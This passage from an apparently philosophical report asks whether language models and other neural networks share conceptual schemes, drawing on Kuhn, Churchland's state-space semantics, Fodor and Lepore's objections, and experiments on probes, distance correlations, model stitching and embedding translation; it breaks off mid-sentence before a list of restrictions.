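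The evidence that models represent truth at all is also mixed. Millière and Buckner discuss four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for an internal state to count as a belief. The state should track the truth, be logically consistent, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide the model's output. Current measurement methods do not meet these conditions. Probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained to tell true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

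A probe that ignores the word "not" can classify plain statements well but their negations badly. Suppose it classifies 95% of plain statements correctly. It labels "Paris is in France" as true, but also labels "Paris is not in France" as true. Because it gives each statement and its negation the same label, it would be right about only 5% of the negations. Such a probe detects something that often accompanies truth, perhaps a resemblance to simple sentences on Wikipedia.

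The probes could be at fault, since a model might represent truth in a way they miss. But Millière and Buckner also mention that models' answers can change with the wording of the prompt, which counts against their having stable beliefs. These results give little support to Fazi's idea of a single coherent whole. They are less of a problem for Denson, who does not claim that a model has beliefs.

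### When an internal structure is about the world

One way to give a model's states content is structural correspondence, a match between relations inside a system and relations among things outside it. For example, Williams describes experiments in which the vectors for colour words had a modest but real tendency to be arranged like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together.

Such a match does not by itself make the vectors represent colours, because matches are too easy to find. By chance, distances in the activity of a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the match, which means that its processing must respond to the internal relations and its success at some task must depend on how closely they correspond to the relations outside the system.

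There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. In an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, a model answering a question about Poland's capital added a vector at certain layers, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector while the model was processing other countries. It changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

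The second condition depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but the news had hardly spread and most people still wrote "Warsaw". A model that gave "Warsaw" as the capital would still succeed if its task were to predict the next word, but would fail if its task were to answer questions correctly.

Williams determines a model's task from its training. In the first stage, an algorithm rewards the model for predicting the next token in real text. Many models then go through a second stage, in which people compare answers and training favours the ones they judge more helpful or honest. Williams argues that this stage can give a model the task of producing true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, similarly argue that training for factual accuracy favours internal states that track the world.

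In both stages the standard is something outside the model, either the next word of an existing text or a person's judgment. So on this account an output can be wrong even if no reader notices, and no matter how well it coheres with the model's encodings. This counts against both of Fazi's claims about truth and error.

It is less clear that human feedback connects a model's internal states to the world. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, thinks that feedback mainly controls the output and leaves the internal representations much as they were, since earlier GPT models showed similar abilities without it. Raters also reward what they believe is true, so raters who had not heard about Kraków would go on rewarding "Warsaw", and Ptolemaic raters would reward "The Sun is a planet". Their feedback would pass on both their beliefs and their way of sorting things into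 kinds.

A model's vectors could also match the world only as a side effect of matching the statistics of text. Colour words might have vectors arranged like colours only because people use the words for similar colours in similar ways. Williams suggests comparing the two explanations in cases where the pattern in the world differs from the pattern in text. For example, texts probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital. Researchers could move a model's vectors closer to the real pattern of capitals, or closer to the pattern of words, and see which change improves its performance more.

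None of the experiments Williams discusses included this comparison. Chen and colleagues came closest. They shifted two models' activations for cities away from the values that matched the cities' real coordinates, and the models became considerably worse at naming each city's country. Shifts in the other direction helped only slightly. But they did not test a rival pattern based on words, and they scored the answers for truth even though both models had completed only the first stage of training.

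The clearest example of a network using a match between its activations and what they represent comes from one trained only on lists of Othello moves. When researchers changed the activations for one square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered position. However, ordinary text is a much less reliable guide to the world than a list of moves is to the board position, which it determines exactly.

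Two sets of kinds conflict only if they sort the same things, so Kuhn's question also depends on whether a model's states are about the world. Suppose a Ptolemaic model and a Copernican model represented only which words occur together in their training texts. The first would group "Sun" with "Mars" and the second would not, and both would be right about their own texts. Their categories would not conflict, just as the two meanings of "kid" (a child and a young goat) do not. If Fazi were right that a model's representations do not refer to our world, its categories could not conflict with ours about planets either. Incommensurability in Kuhn's local sense requires the shared objects that Denson insists on.

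## Whether two networks can share a concept

Even if two networks both represent Mars and the Sun, a researcher has to decide which of their categories to compare before checking whether the networks sort the two bodies into conflicting kinds. A researcher comparing two astronomers can start from their words, but activation vectors have no words attached, and two networks' vectors may differ in length. In the 1990s the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that nobody had a workable way of making such comparisons. The philosopher Paul Churchland thought the geometry of the vectors provided one.

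### Concepts as regions in a space

Churchland's theory, state-space semantics, treats concepts as points, regions or trajectories in a layer's activation space that matter to how the system functions (Churchland 2007, *Neurosemantics*, in *Neurophilosophy at Work*). The activation space is the set of all vectors the layer could produce, with one dimension for each unit.

In *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Matthew J. Brown gives the example of a network that learns to classify photographs of faces as male or female. Male faces come to produce vectors in one region of the space and female faces in another, with ambiguous faces near the border. The regions also help when a photograph is blurred or partly covered, since the network can often still produce the vector of a complete face and classify the photograph correctly.

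On this theory, concepts are similar in meaning when they are close together in the space. A network's concept of a cat resembles its concept of a dog more than its concept of a truck if the cat region is nearer to the dog region than to the truck region. Churchland wanted to extend this to pairs of thinkers, so that my concept of a dog would resemble yours if the two had similar positions. He thought no two people portray the world in quite the same way, so he expected their concepts to be similar rather than identical.

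Churchland developed the theory for the small networks of the 1980s and 1990s. Brown, whose dissertation Churchland supervised, thinks it applies to language models with minor changes, because they too consist of layers of units joined by weights. Churchland often criticised language as a poor medium for representing things, and language models learn about the world second-hand, through text. But Brown expects them to form maps of whatever structure the text has. This makes it reasonable to describe a language model's concepts as regions, though it doesn't explain how to tell when two models have the same concept.

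### The problem of matching dimensions

Suppose two networks both represent dogs by the vector (4, 1). If the first number stands for size in one network and tameness in the other, the agreement is a coincidence. Fodor and Lepore centred their objection on this point in *Holism* (1992), in a passage that Laakso and Cottrell quote at length in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998). Fodor and Lepore argued that two positions are comparable only if they are in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meaning. The theory would then depend on sameness of meaning, which it was supposed to do without.

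This leaves Churchland with a dilemma. If he says that the dimensions of two spaces have the same content, he is relying on identity of content, at least for the dimensions. If he says they don't, similar positions in the two spaces are no evidence of similar concepts.

*Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) describes how Fodor later used the same argument against people who explain similar concepts by shared beliefs. On their view, you and I might have similar concepts of George Washington because we agree about most of what he did. Fodor replies that if the beliefs we agree on are literally the same, then some contents are identical after all, and if they are only similar, then the explanation assumes the similarity of content it was meant to explain.

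The two sides exchanged further replies in 1993 and 1996. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, restated two other questions about the dimensions. One is how to choose them. A theorist could place apples in a space of colours, because typical apples are red, or red in a space of fruits, because typical red is the red of apples. The choice matters because a space of faces with a dimension for nose width may predict which faces people find alike, but would stop doing so if that dimension measured the person's weight instead.

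The other question is what gives a dimension its meaning. Its relations to the concepts in the space can't, because those concepts get their meaning from the dimensions. Churchland could say that a dimension stands for redness because red things cause high values on it. Fodor and Lepore don't object to this, but they ask why the concept of a dog shouldn't then get its meaning directly from dogs. If it did, the concept's position in the space wouldn't be needed to explain its meaning.

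### Networks with different information

Two thinkers may also have different information about the same thing. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people whose concepts of Nebraska match, except that one believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space then has a dimension that the second's lacks, and the theory doesn't define similarity between spaces with different dimensions. Philosophers call such beliefs collateral information, because they seem to be about the thing without being part of the concept.

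People can also share dimensions but weight them differently. One person may think being well read is important for philosophers but not for engineers, while another thinks the reverse. Fodor and Lepore ask how different this makes the two people's concepts of philosophers and engineers, and see no principle for answering it.

This problem is especially severe for neural networks, since two networks trained on different texts will differ in thousands of such details. If every detail counts, no two networks share a concept. To count only some of them, the theory needs a way to separate what belongs to the concept of Nebraska from what is merely true of Nebraska, and Fodor and Lepore doubt that anyone has one. They trace the difficulty to the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which Quine rejected.

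### Distances instead of positions

In 1998 Churchland gave up the idea that a concept's content depends on its position relative to the axes. According to a passage quoted in Shea's *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), a point gets its content from its position relative to all the other meaningful points and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment. Kuhn had argued the same way with his two maps that give Chicago different coordinates.

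Imagine a network A with two units that represents three colours. Network B has the same arrangement, but rotated, so that each vector (x, y) in A becomes (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y) in B:

| Colour | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Yellow | (3, 0) | (1.8, 2.4) |
| Blue | (0, 4) | (−3.2, 2.4) |

The first unit in network A responds only to yellow and the second only to blue. In network B both units respond to both colours, so nobody could pair the units of the two networks by what they respond to. The distances in network A are:

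| A | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Yellow | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue | 4 | 5 | 0 |

In network B, the distance from red to yellow is √(1.8² + 2.4²) = 3, the distance from red to blue is √(3.2² + 2.4²) = 4, and the distance from yellow to blue is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5:

| B | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Yellow | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue | 4 | 5 | 0 |

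The two matrices are the same. To get a single score, Laakso and Cottrell list the distance for each pair of items once and compute the correlation between the two lists. Here both lists are 3, 4 and 5, so the correlation is 1. The networks could have different numbers of units, since the calculation uses only distances. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that the comparison doesn't require knowing what the dimensions mean, or even how many there are.

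Their score still depends on a decision about which differences to ignore. If every distance in network B doubled, to 6, 8 and 10, the correlation would remain 1, which seems right for a change of scale. But it would also remain 1 if ten were added to each original distance instead, giving 13, 14 and 15, although the three colours would then be almost equally far apart. Churchland's measure divides the difference between the two networks' distances for each pair of items by their sum, then subtracts the average of these fractions from 1. It gives about 0.67 for the doubled distances and 0.44 for those increased by ten. Fodor and Lepore's complaint that things are only ever similar in some respect therefore applies to distance patterns too.

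### Networks that learned colours

Laakso and Cottrell, a philosopher and a computer scientist, tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They wanted to know whether networks with different "senses" would arrange the samples alike, so they presented the samples in four codes:

- The real code gave the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths, as numbers between 0 and 1.
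- The binary code wrote each of the 12 readings as eight binary digits, which made 96 inputs.
- The Gaussian code spread each reading over five inputs, with the highest values near the true intensity.
- The sequential code gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, as three separate digits.

The sequential code contained no measurement of light, but it could still work because the list was sorted by colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on.

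In the first experiment, every network had a middle layer of three units, and Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each code from different random starting weights. They then compared the distances between samples in the middle layers. In the second experiment, they varied the size of the middle layer from one unit to ten and used only the sequential code and a fuller real code with 61 wavelengths. Networks with one or two middle units failed to learn the task. The others gave these results:

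| Networks compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| Same code, three middle units | above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian codes, three middle units | above 0.8 |
| Real code, three to ten middle units | 0.934 on average |
| Sequential code, three to ten middle units | 0.934 on average |
| Real against sequential code, second experiment | about 0.3 |

In the second experiment, distances in the middle layer correlated at only 0.232 on average with distances between the real codes, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs. Shea also cites a study by Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task reached quite different arrangements, so a shared task does not guarantee a match. The agreement across sizes is therefore good evidence that the number of units matters little. The agreement across codes is less impressive, because the real and Gaussian inputs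 were already almost perfectly correlated, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6.

A high score also doesn't show that two networks arrange the colours in the same way. Every network learned the same five categories, so the same pairs of samples, about a fifth of the total, shared a category in every network. Suppose two networks each map every category to a single point, but the distances between categories in one network are unrelated to those in the other. If those distances typically vary by a quarter of their mean, the correlation is still 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.25²) ≈ 0.76. Two networks could score that well with red next to purple in one and next to green in the other. Both would classify the same samples as red, but Kuhn also counted the arrangement of the kinds as part of a lexicon.

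The low figure of about 0.3 is the most directly relevant to conceptual schemes. Both sets of networks had learned to name the colours, yet the distances in their middle layers had little in common. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this mostly to shorter training, since the corresponding figures in the first experiment were higher. If they are right, the difference might have shrunk with more training. Even so, networks can evidently agree on the names of colours well before their middle layers arrange the colours in similar ways.

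Laakso and Cottrell published a fuller version in 2000. According to Shea, they ranked pairs of samples by distance, compared the rankings between networks, and again found high agreement between networks with at least three middle units. This method is very close to representational similarity analysis, and researchers now use similar scores on much larger models. Townsend (2023) extended the original method to a broad range of new networks to evaluate philosophical accounts such as Churchland's.

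### The reply in "All at Sea in Semantic Space"

Churchland thought the colour networks had answered Fodor and Lepore. They replied that he had answered a different question, because the dimensions of a semantic space are properties, such as hardness, while those of a neural space are units. Laakso and Cottrell had shown how systems with different numbers of units could be in similar states. Fodor and Lepore compared this to explaining how a tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers, which in their view is interesting but isn't about meaning.

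The networks with the sequential code illustrate their point. Such a network sorts samples by their place in a list, so one could say it has learned about the list and has no concept of colour. Even if its middle layer came to match that of a network that received light readings, the match would not make it represent light.

Churchland replied that his measure compares abstract structure, not physical states. Brains and electronic systems could share such a structure without sharing any physical details, and it is at least a candidate for meaning. He also thought the two sides wanted to explain different things. Fodor and Lepore took a concept's content to be the thing in the world it is causally connected to, whatever the thinker believes about that thing, whereas Churchland took it to be how the concept portrays the world, which depends on the thinker's beliefs and may be badly wrong.

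Fodor and Lepore also used an example about rocks to show that extra dimensions can change a concept. Suppose my space has only dimensions such as hardness and weight. Your space has these too, and rocks have the same values on them in both spaces, but yours also has a dimension for being alive, and you think rocks are very much alive. It seems wrong to say that we have similar concepts of a rock just because your space contains mine.

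We can put invented numbers on the example:

| Thing | Hardness | Weight | Being alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Brick | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Dog | 2 | 5 | 9 |

On the first two dimensions, the rock is at distance 1 from the brick and about 7.6 from the dog. With all three, it is about 9.1 from the brick and still 7.6 from the dog, so rocks are now more like dogs than like bricks. The correlation between the two sets of distances is about 0.11. The example shows that a concept can be lost even when a larger space contains the smaller one. It doesn't refute the method of comparing distances, because the low correlation reflects the change.

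Shea thinks Fodor and Lepore were wrong to keep treating each unit as standing for a property, so that adding a unit to a layer would add a dimension of meaning. He finds their reading understandable, because Churchland had not clearly dropped the assumption himself. Shea proposes that content belongs to clusters of vectors instead. Two layers of different sizes can sort the same samples into the same clusters, and those clusters then have the same content. His proposal fits current language models better than the old assumption, because a single unit in these models often responds to several unrelated things.

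On Shea's account, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is good evidence that two networks share content if they learned from the same samples and give the same answers, but a low score is not good evidence that their content differs, because they might have clusters for the same colours and arrange them differently. Shea can say this because he ties the content of a cluster to the things it refers to. The test then helps to find the clusters, but something outside the geometry determines their content.

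### Whether similar content is enough

Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similarity of content could replace sameness of content in a theory of meaning. This objection would apply even if Churchland could measure similarity perfectly. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Imitation diamonds are made to be similar to diamonds, but someone who wants a diamond may have no interest in them.

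Similarity is also not transitive. Cats and leopards are both felines, so "cat" resembles a word in the sentence "the leopard is on the mat". Leopards and explosions are both dangerous, so that sentence resembles "the explosion caused a lot of damage" in one respect. Yet nothing in the second sentence is close in meaning to "cat". Fodor and Lepore conclude that a theory based on similarity could not derive sentence meanings from word meanings, or produce a finite manual for translating infinitely many sentences.

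They expected Churchland to answer that he was offering a new kind of semantics with new problems to solve, and they weren't tempted by that answer. Similarity may well be enough for predicting which words a network will confuse, but it isn't enough for translation in Kuhn's sense, which has to preserve truth every time. The Ptolemaic and Copernican kinds of planet are fairly similar, since they share five of the eight bodies that belong to either. But "the Sun is a planet" is true if "planet" means the Ptolemaic kind and false if it means the Copernican kind. Two categories can therefore have a high similarity score and still be incommensurable.

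### Finding the pairs without labels

Laakso and Cottrell knew which points to compare across the two networks because the same colour sample had produced them. Churchland later acknowledged that this relied on a causal link to the outside world. The philosopher Evan Tiffany thought this looked like cheating in a theory that located meaning in internal structure, so Churchland proposed to match the points by geometry alone.

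His procedure treats the concepts of each network as the corners of a solid. The researcher removes all the labels, lays the longest edge of one solid along the longest edge of the other, and rotates one until the corners coincide. The researcher also has to try the mirror image, because it has the same distances between corners. If the solids are identical and irregular, only one position makes them coincide, and the corners that meet represent concepts with the same meaning. If the solids differ slightly, the researcher looks for the closest fit.

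The procedure fails if the arrangement is symmetrical. Suppose a network places four concepts at the corners of a square, with "man" at (0, 0), "woman" at (1, 0), "king" at (0, 1) and "queen" at (1, 1). Neighbouring corners are 1 apart and opposite corners are √2 apart. We can match this square to itself by sending "man" to any of the four corners. "Woman" and "king" must then go to the two neighbouring corners, in either order, and "queen" takes the one that remains. So 4 × 2 = 8 of the 24 possible matchings preserve every distance. One of them swaps "man" with "woman" and "king" with "queen", and another swaps only "woman" with "king". We cannot tell from an unlabelled distance matrix which of the eight is right.

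Churchland accepted that such cases are possible and called them translational indeterminacy. He compared them to a drawing of a bearded face that looks the same upside down because the beard becomes the hair. He didn't think they mattered much, since a network with millions of different weights is very unlikely to produce a perfectly symmetrical arrangement.

The psychologists Goldstone and Rogosky tested a similar idea with a program that receives only the distances between concepts within each of two systems. It begins by giving every pair of concepts, one from each system, a strength of about 0.5. A pair gains strength if its two members have similar distances to other concepts that the program is already beginning to match, and loses strength if either member is also being matched with a different concept. To test the program, they scattered points at random in a plane, copied them and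 shifted the copies slightly.

When the points shifted by about 0.3% of the plane's width, the program matched all of them correctly in fewer than half of the trials with three points, 74% of those with five and 92% of those with fifteen. More concepts make the task easier because each one helps to identify the others. When the shifts doubled to about 0.6%, the success rate for fifteen points fell to 17%. This is still far above chance, which is less than one in a trillion, but separately trained networks usually differ by much more than these shifts. Goldstone and Rogosky also found that even a little outside information helped the program, and they concluded that links to the world and relations between concepts work best together.

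Irregularity doesn't guarantee the right answer either, as the invented Ptolemaic and Copernican networks from the beginning of the report show. Their vectors are irregular, so Churchland's procedure finds only one perfect fit. It pairs Mars with Mars and Jupiter with Jupiter, but it pairs the Ptolemaic Sun with the Copernican Earth and the Ptolemaic Earth with the Copernican Sun:

| Ptolemaic pair | Copernican pair | Distance in both |
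|---|---|---|
| Mars and Jupiter | Mars and Jupiter | 1 |
| Mars and Sun | Mars and Earth | 1 |
| Jupiter and Sun | Jupiter and Earth | 1.4 |
| Sun and Earth | Earth and Sun | 5 |
| Mars and Earth | Mars and Sun | 5.7 |
| Jupiter and Earth | Jupiter and Sun | 6.4 |

Churchland's measure gives this pairing a perfect score, so the two astronomies would count as the same conceptual framework. If we pair the bodies by name instead, his measure falls to about 0.55 and the correlation of the distances to about −0.45. The disagreement about the Sun and the Earth therefore appears only if we use something other than the geometry to identify which point is the Sun.

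Churchland could fairly object that four concepts are too few. In a large network, the Earth would also lie near soil and oceans, and the Sun near daylight and heat. If the two networks agreed about these, the best overall fit would pair one network's Sun with the other's, and the difference over planets would be a local mismatch. So the geometry can reveal a difference in kinds only if the networks agree about much else. Kuhn assumed such agreement in his late work, and Davidson insisted on it.

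### Comparing schemes

If Fodor and Lepore were right that nobody can compare content across networks, a researcher could not say whether two networks have the same conceptual scheme or different ones, because finding a difference also requires matching their categories. So the objection does not support the idea that networks have alien concepts. Davidson reached a similar position by a different argument when he refused to say that all speakers share one scheme.

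Kuhn's question, however, requires less than Churchland and his critics were arguing about. A researcher can identify the individual bodies and see how each network groups them, without first establishing that the two networks have the same concept of a planet. Identifying the bodies is fairly easy with images, since a photograph of Mars shows Mars whatever a network does with it. This approach also suggests an answer to Fodor and Lepore, who asked what is left for position to explain once causes have fixed what a concept is about. Causal links could determine which point stands for Mars, while the positions of the points show which other bodies the network treats as the same kind of thing.

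Language models are harder to compare, because their inputs are words and two models can group the same word differently. A researcher who pairs the models' vectors for "planet" because the spelling is the same assumes part of what the comparison is supposed to test. Names such as "Mars" and "Saturn" are safer, since Kuhn thought they survive a change of scheme.

Churchland suggested that two frameworks approximate what philosophers call incommensurable frameworks if the best fit between them scores below about one half. Incommensurability in this sense is closer to the total failure of translation that Davidson attacked than to Kuhn's late view, because the kind of local mismatch that interested Kuhn would barely lower the score.

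The problem of collateral information also remains. Two networks may place Mars slightly differently because one has learned the wrong length for the Martian year, or because only one counts the Earth as a planet. Churchland can accept this, because he thinks all of a thinker's beliefs contribute to meaning, so every difference in belief is also a small difference in concepts. Kuhn can't accept this, because he held that people with the same scheme can disagree about the facts. A distance matrix shows how much the position of Mars differs between the networks, but not whether the difference comes from a belief about the length of its year or from a different set of kinds.

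## Learned maps between networks as tests of translation

Comparing distances can show that two networks place Mars differently, but not whether one network could use the other's vectors. Researchers can test this by training a rule that converts one network's vectors into the other's. Once trained, the rule is fixed and requires no judgment to apply, much like the translation manual Kuhn thought the two astronomies lacked.

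### Stitching

The oldest such test is stitching, which joins the early layers of one network (the sender) to the late layers of another (the receiver):

1. Freeze both networks so that none of their weights can change.
2. Keep the sender's layers up to some point and the receiver's layers after a matching point.
3. Put a small map between them, usually a linear one, which computes weighted sums of the sender's numbers and adds constants.
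4. Train only the map, using examples with known answers.
5. Test the joined network on new examples and subtract the receiver's own error rate. The difference is the stitching penalty.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method with networks that classify photographs. Their receiver misclassified 43% of the test photographs on its own. One sender had learned from the same collection of photographs, another from photographs of places, and another from both. The joined networks had these error rates:

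| Layer at the join | Same photographs | Places | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

When Lenc and Vedaldi joined layers from different networks without a trained map, the error rate was above 99%. With a map, the first layers were interchangeable, but later layers were less so, especially when the map took its input from a network trained on places. They concluded that early layers hold general-purpose image codes and later ones are more specific to the task.

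Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to test whether all good networks have similar internal representations. They trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights and could join them at any layer with a loss of accuracy of at most about 3 percentage points. When one network had learned its features with labels and the other without, the loss was at most about 5 points. They also trained a sender only to separate animals from objects such as ships and trucks. A ten-class receiver performed about as well with the first half of this sender's layers as with its own, so those layers had evidently kept finer distinctions than the sender's training required.

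Stitching can succeed in one direction and fail in the other, unlike a comparison of distances. Bansal and colleagues improved a narrow network by giving it the early layers of a wider one, but the reverse did not work. This asymmetry is useful for comparing schemes because, if one network makes all of another's distinctions and some more, a map should work only from the richer network to the poorer one. Maps between the one-unit codes for Ptolemaic and Copernican planets, with their outputs of +1 and −1, would fail in both directions.

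### Shared anchors

Stitching needs labelled examples to train the map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, found a way to do without a trained map. They choose some inputs as anchors, run them through both networks, and describe every other input by the similarity of its vector to each anchor's vector:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₙ))

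Here x is the input's vector, each a is an anchor's vector, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The result is called a relative representation.

The rotated colour networks from the previous section show why this works. Yellow and blue were at (3, 0) and (0, 4) in network A, and at (1.8, 2.4) and (−3.2, 2.4) in network B. If green is at (3, 4) in network A, the rotation puts it at (−1.4, 4.8) in network B. With yellow and blue as anchors, green is represented by its cosines with them, which are (0.6, 0.8) in both networks because a rotation changes no angles. Late layers trained on such lists of cosines can then take them as input from either network.

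The method assumes that separately trained networks differ only by changes that preserve angles, which is roughly true in many cases. Moschella and colleagues compared about 20,000 English words in two sets of word vectors made from different texts. The two vectors for a word had an average cosine of 0.01, so they were practically unrelated. After conversion with 300 anchors, the average was 0.86. However, the reported overlap implies that only about five or six of each word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both sets. Moschella and colleagues attribute the mismatches to semantic differences, so they are the places to look for a difference in kinds.

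They also trained a classifier to judge English product reviews as good or bad, then gave it reviews encoded by networks for other languages. With ordinary vectors it scored between 44 and 54 out of 100, about as well as guessing. With relative representations it scored 83 for Spanish, 78 for French and 66 for Japanese, compared with 90 for English.

The anchors for this test were English reviews and their machine translations, so the method extends an existing translation. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) also describes it as relying on a known correspondence between the two networks' data. Two astronomies offer such a correspondence, since names such as "Mars" and "Saturn" survive the change of scheme. The method also trains no map, which avoids the risk that a trained map would learn the receiver's categories and hide a mismatch.

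### Translation without paired examples

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also dropped the shared anchors. They worked with text embeddings, in which a single vector represents a whole passage. They trained their program, vec2vec, on a million vectors from one model and a million from another. The two models had embedded different passages, and vec2vec received only the vectors, not the text.

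An adapter converts the first model's vectors into a shared space, where a network common to both models processes them. Another adapter then converts the result into the second model's space. Translation in the opposite direction works the same way. Training uses four loss terms, which are quantities that it tries to reduce:

| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | Differences that a separate classifier can detect between translated and genuine vectors, or between the two models' vectors in the shared space |
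| Reconstruction | ‖R(x) − x‖², the change in a vector x after it enters the shared space and returns to its own model's space |
| Cycle consistency | ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², the change in x after translation into the other model's space and back |
| Vector space preservation | Mismatches between the similarities among translated vectors and those in the target space |

To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues translated a passage's vector and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine vectors from the second model belonged to the same passage. They tested all 20 ordered pairs of five text models. In six pairs, both models were built on the same older model, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. In the other fourteen, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, while vec2vec found the right passage 82 to 100% of the time. All the loss terms they tested mattered. For one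 pair, accuracy fell from 91% to about zero when they removed any one of the cycle-consistency term, the preservation term, or the part of the adversarial term that applies to the shared space.

Vec2vec suggests that Churchland was largely right that geometry alone can match the concepts of two systems, at least when there are very many points and both models have processed similar text.

It does much worse on unfamiliar material. When Jha and colleagues trained it on questions and Wikipedia passages and then tested it on medical records, accuracy fell from 95% to 8% for one pair of models and from 84% to 1% for another. The average cosine between a translated vector and the correct one hardly changed, going from 0.87 to 0.85 for the first pair and from 0.83 to 0.82 for the second. An average cosine of 0.85 therefore doesn't show that a map can distinguish one record from another.

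The program could also find a perfect match that is wrong. Swapping the two numbers in every vector of the invented Ptolemaic network gives exactly the four Copernican vectors, but it maps the Sun to the Earth, as Churchland's procedure did. None of the four terms would penalise the swap. A classifier could not tell the translated set from the genuine one, every round trip would return to its starting point, and all the similarities between vectors would be preserved. Jha and colleagues could rule out such errors because they knew which passage each vector came from.

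### Stitching unrelated networks

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, argue that successful stitching does not show that two networks represent similar information. In one test, the receiver had learned to recognise grey handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, while the sender had learned only to tell plain coloured squares apart. The researchers trained the map between them on coloured squares, with red labelled 0, green labelled 1 and so on. The joined network classified every square correctly, whichever layer they joined it at, although the squares contained no digits.

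Smith and colleagues also joined all but the last layer of a network that classifies photographs to the last layer of one that recognises birdsong. The combined network classified photographs from ten classes with 88% accuracy, compared with the birdsong network's 78% on its own task. In another test, they replaced the sender with random vectors scattered around a central point for each class. A photograph classifier that received these vectors at its third block of layers or later sorted them with 97 to 100% accuracy, compared with 76% for real photographs. Not every combination worked, and joins at early layers often failed.

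They also joined a digit classifier to itself and moved every label up by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The map learned this shift too, especially in later layers. Such a map would mistranslate every digit and still get full marks on the standard test.

The likely explanation is that the senders' vectors form tight, well-separated clusters. If there are ten clusters with linearly independent means, a linear map can send each cluster to where the receiver represents a particular digit, so the map works as a list of ten pairings. A map between two layers of 512 units has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights, which is plenty for such a list. Smith and colleagues support this explanation by showing that accuracy falls when they scatter the random vectors more widely.

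Some of Smith and colleagues' examples matter less for Kuhn than for them. They would count two bird classifiers as different if one relied on shape and the other on plumage, whereas Kuhn's two birdwatchers share a lexicon although they recognise ducks by different features. In another experiment, they trained the map on digits whose background colour always matched the digit. A sender that used colour could then be stitched to a receiver that used shape. Kuhn would see no problem with that, because the two networks sort those pictures identically. The coloured squares and the shifted labels are more serious, because in those cases the map connects things that do not belong together.

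### A stricter stitching test

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, respond by also testing which differences between pictures the two networks ignore. They start with random noise and adjust it until the sender's early layers produce almost the same vector for it as for an ordinary picture, such as a photograph of a cat, so the sender cannot distinguish the two. They train the map on such images, with the receiver's own output for each image as the target, and test the joined network on ordinary pictures. If the receiver also classifies the adjusted noise as a cat, the map learns to connect the sender's cat vector with the output "cat". Otherwise it learns to connect that vector with whatever the receiver outputs for the noise.

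One sender had been trained on pictures with added coloured pixels that revealed the class. Ordinary stitching showed it to be very similar to a normal classifier in the deeper layers, but in the stricter test the similarity fell to chance. A sender that differed from the receiver only in its random starting weights scored much higher on this test. The stricter test also found differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to cause errors, although these networks had looked alike under ordinary stitching.

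This is a good test of whether two networks use the same information, at least for the image classifiers in the study, but it is too strict as a test of shared schemes. Suppose one birdwatcher recognises ducks by neck and colouring, and another by call and gait. They would disagree about a model with a duck's neck and colouring but the wrong call and gait, so they would fail the test even if they agreed about every real bird. Kuhn's question depends on how the networks sort the things that actually occur, and on what they predict about them.

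### Translation or language learning

The main problem with stitching is that a map with enough adjustable weights can learn the receiver's categories from scratch using the labelled examples. In Kuhn's terms, this is learning the other language, which he thought was always possible, so it doesn't show whether a translation exists.

Bansal and colleagues knew that if researchers retrain all the receiver's late layers, the joined network can do well even when the sender is an untrained network with random weights. They therefore kept the map simple and checked that random senders did badly, especially at later layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests a similar check to measure the amount of unwanted learning. But using a simple map does not always prevent the problem. *Model Stitching* (2022) reported unexpected behaviour in small networks, and according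 to Smith and colleagues, its maps could carry vectors from a late layer back to a much earlier one with high accuracy. Smith and colleagues' own experiment with random vectors shows that a sender can pass the test without having learned anything.

Four restrictions would help to separate translation from language learning:

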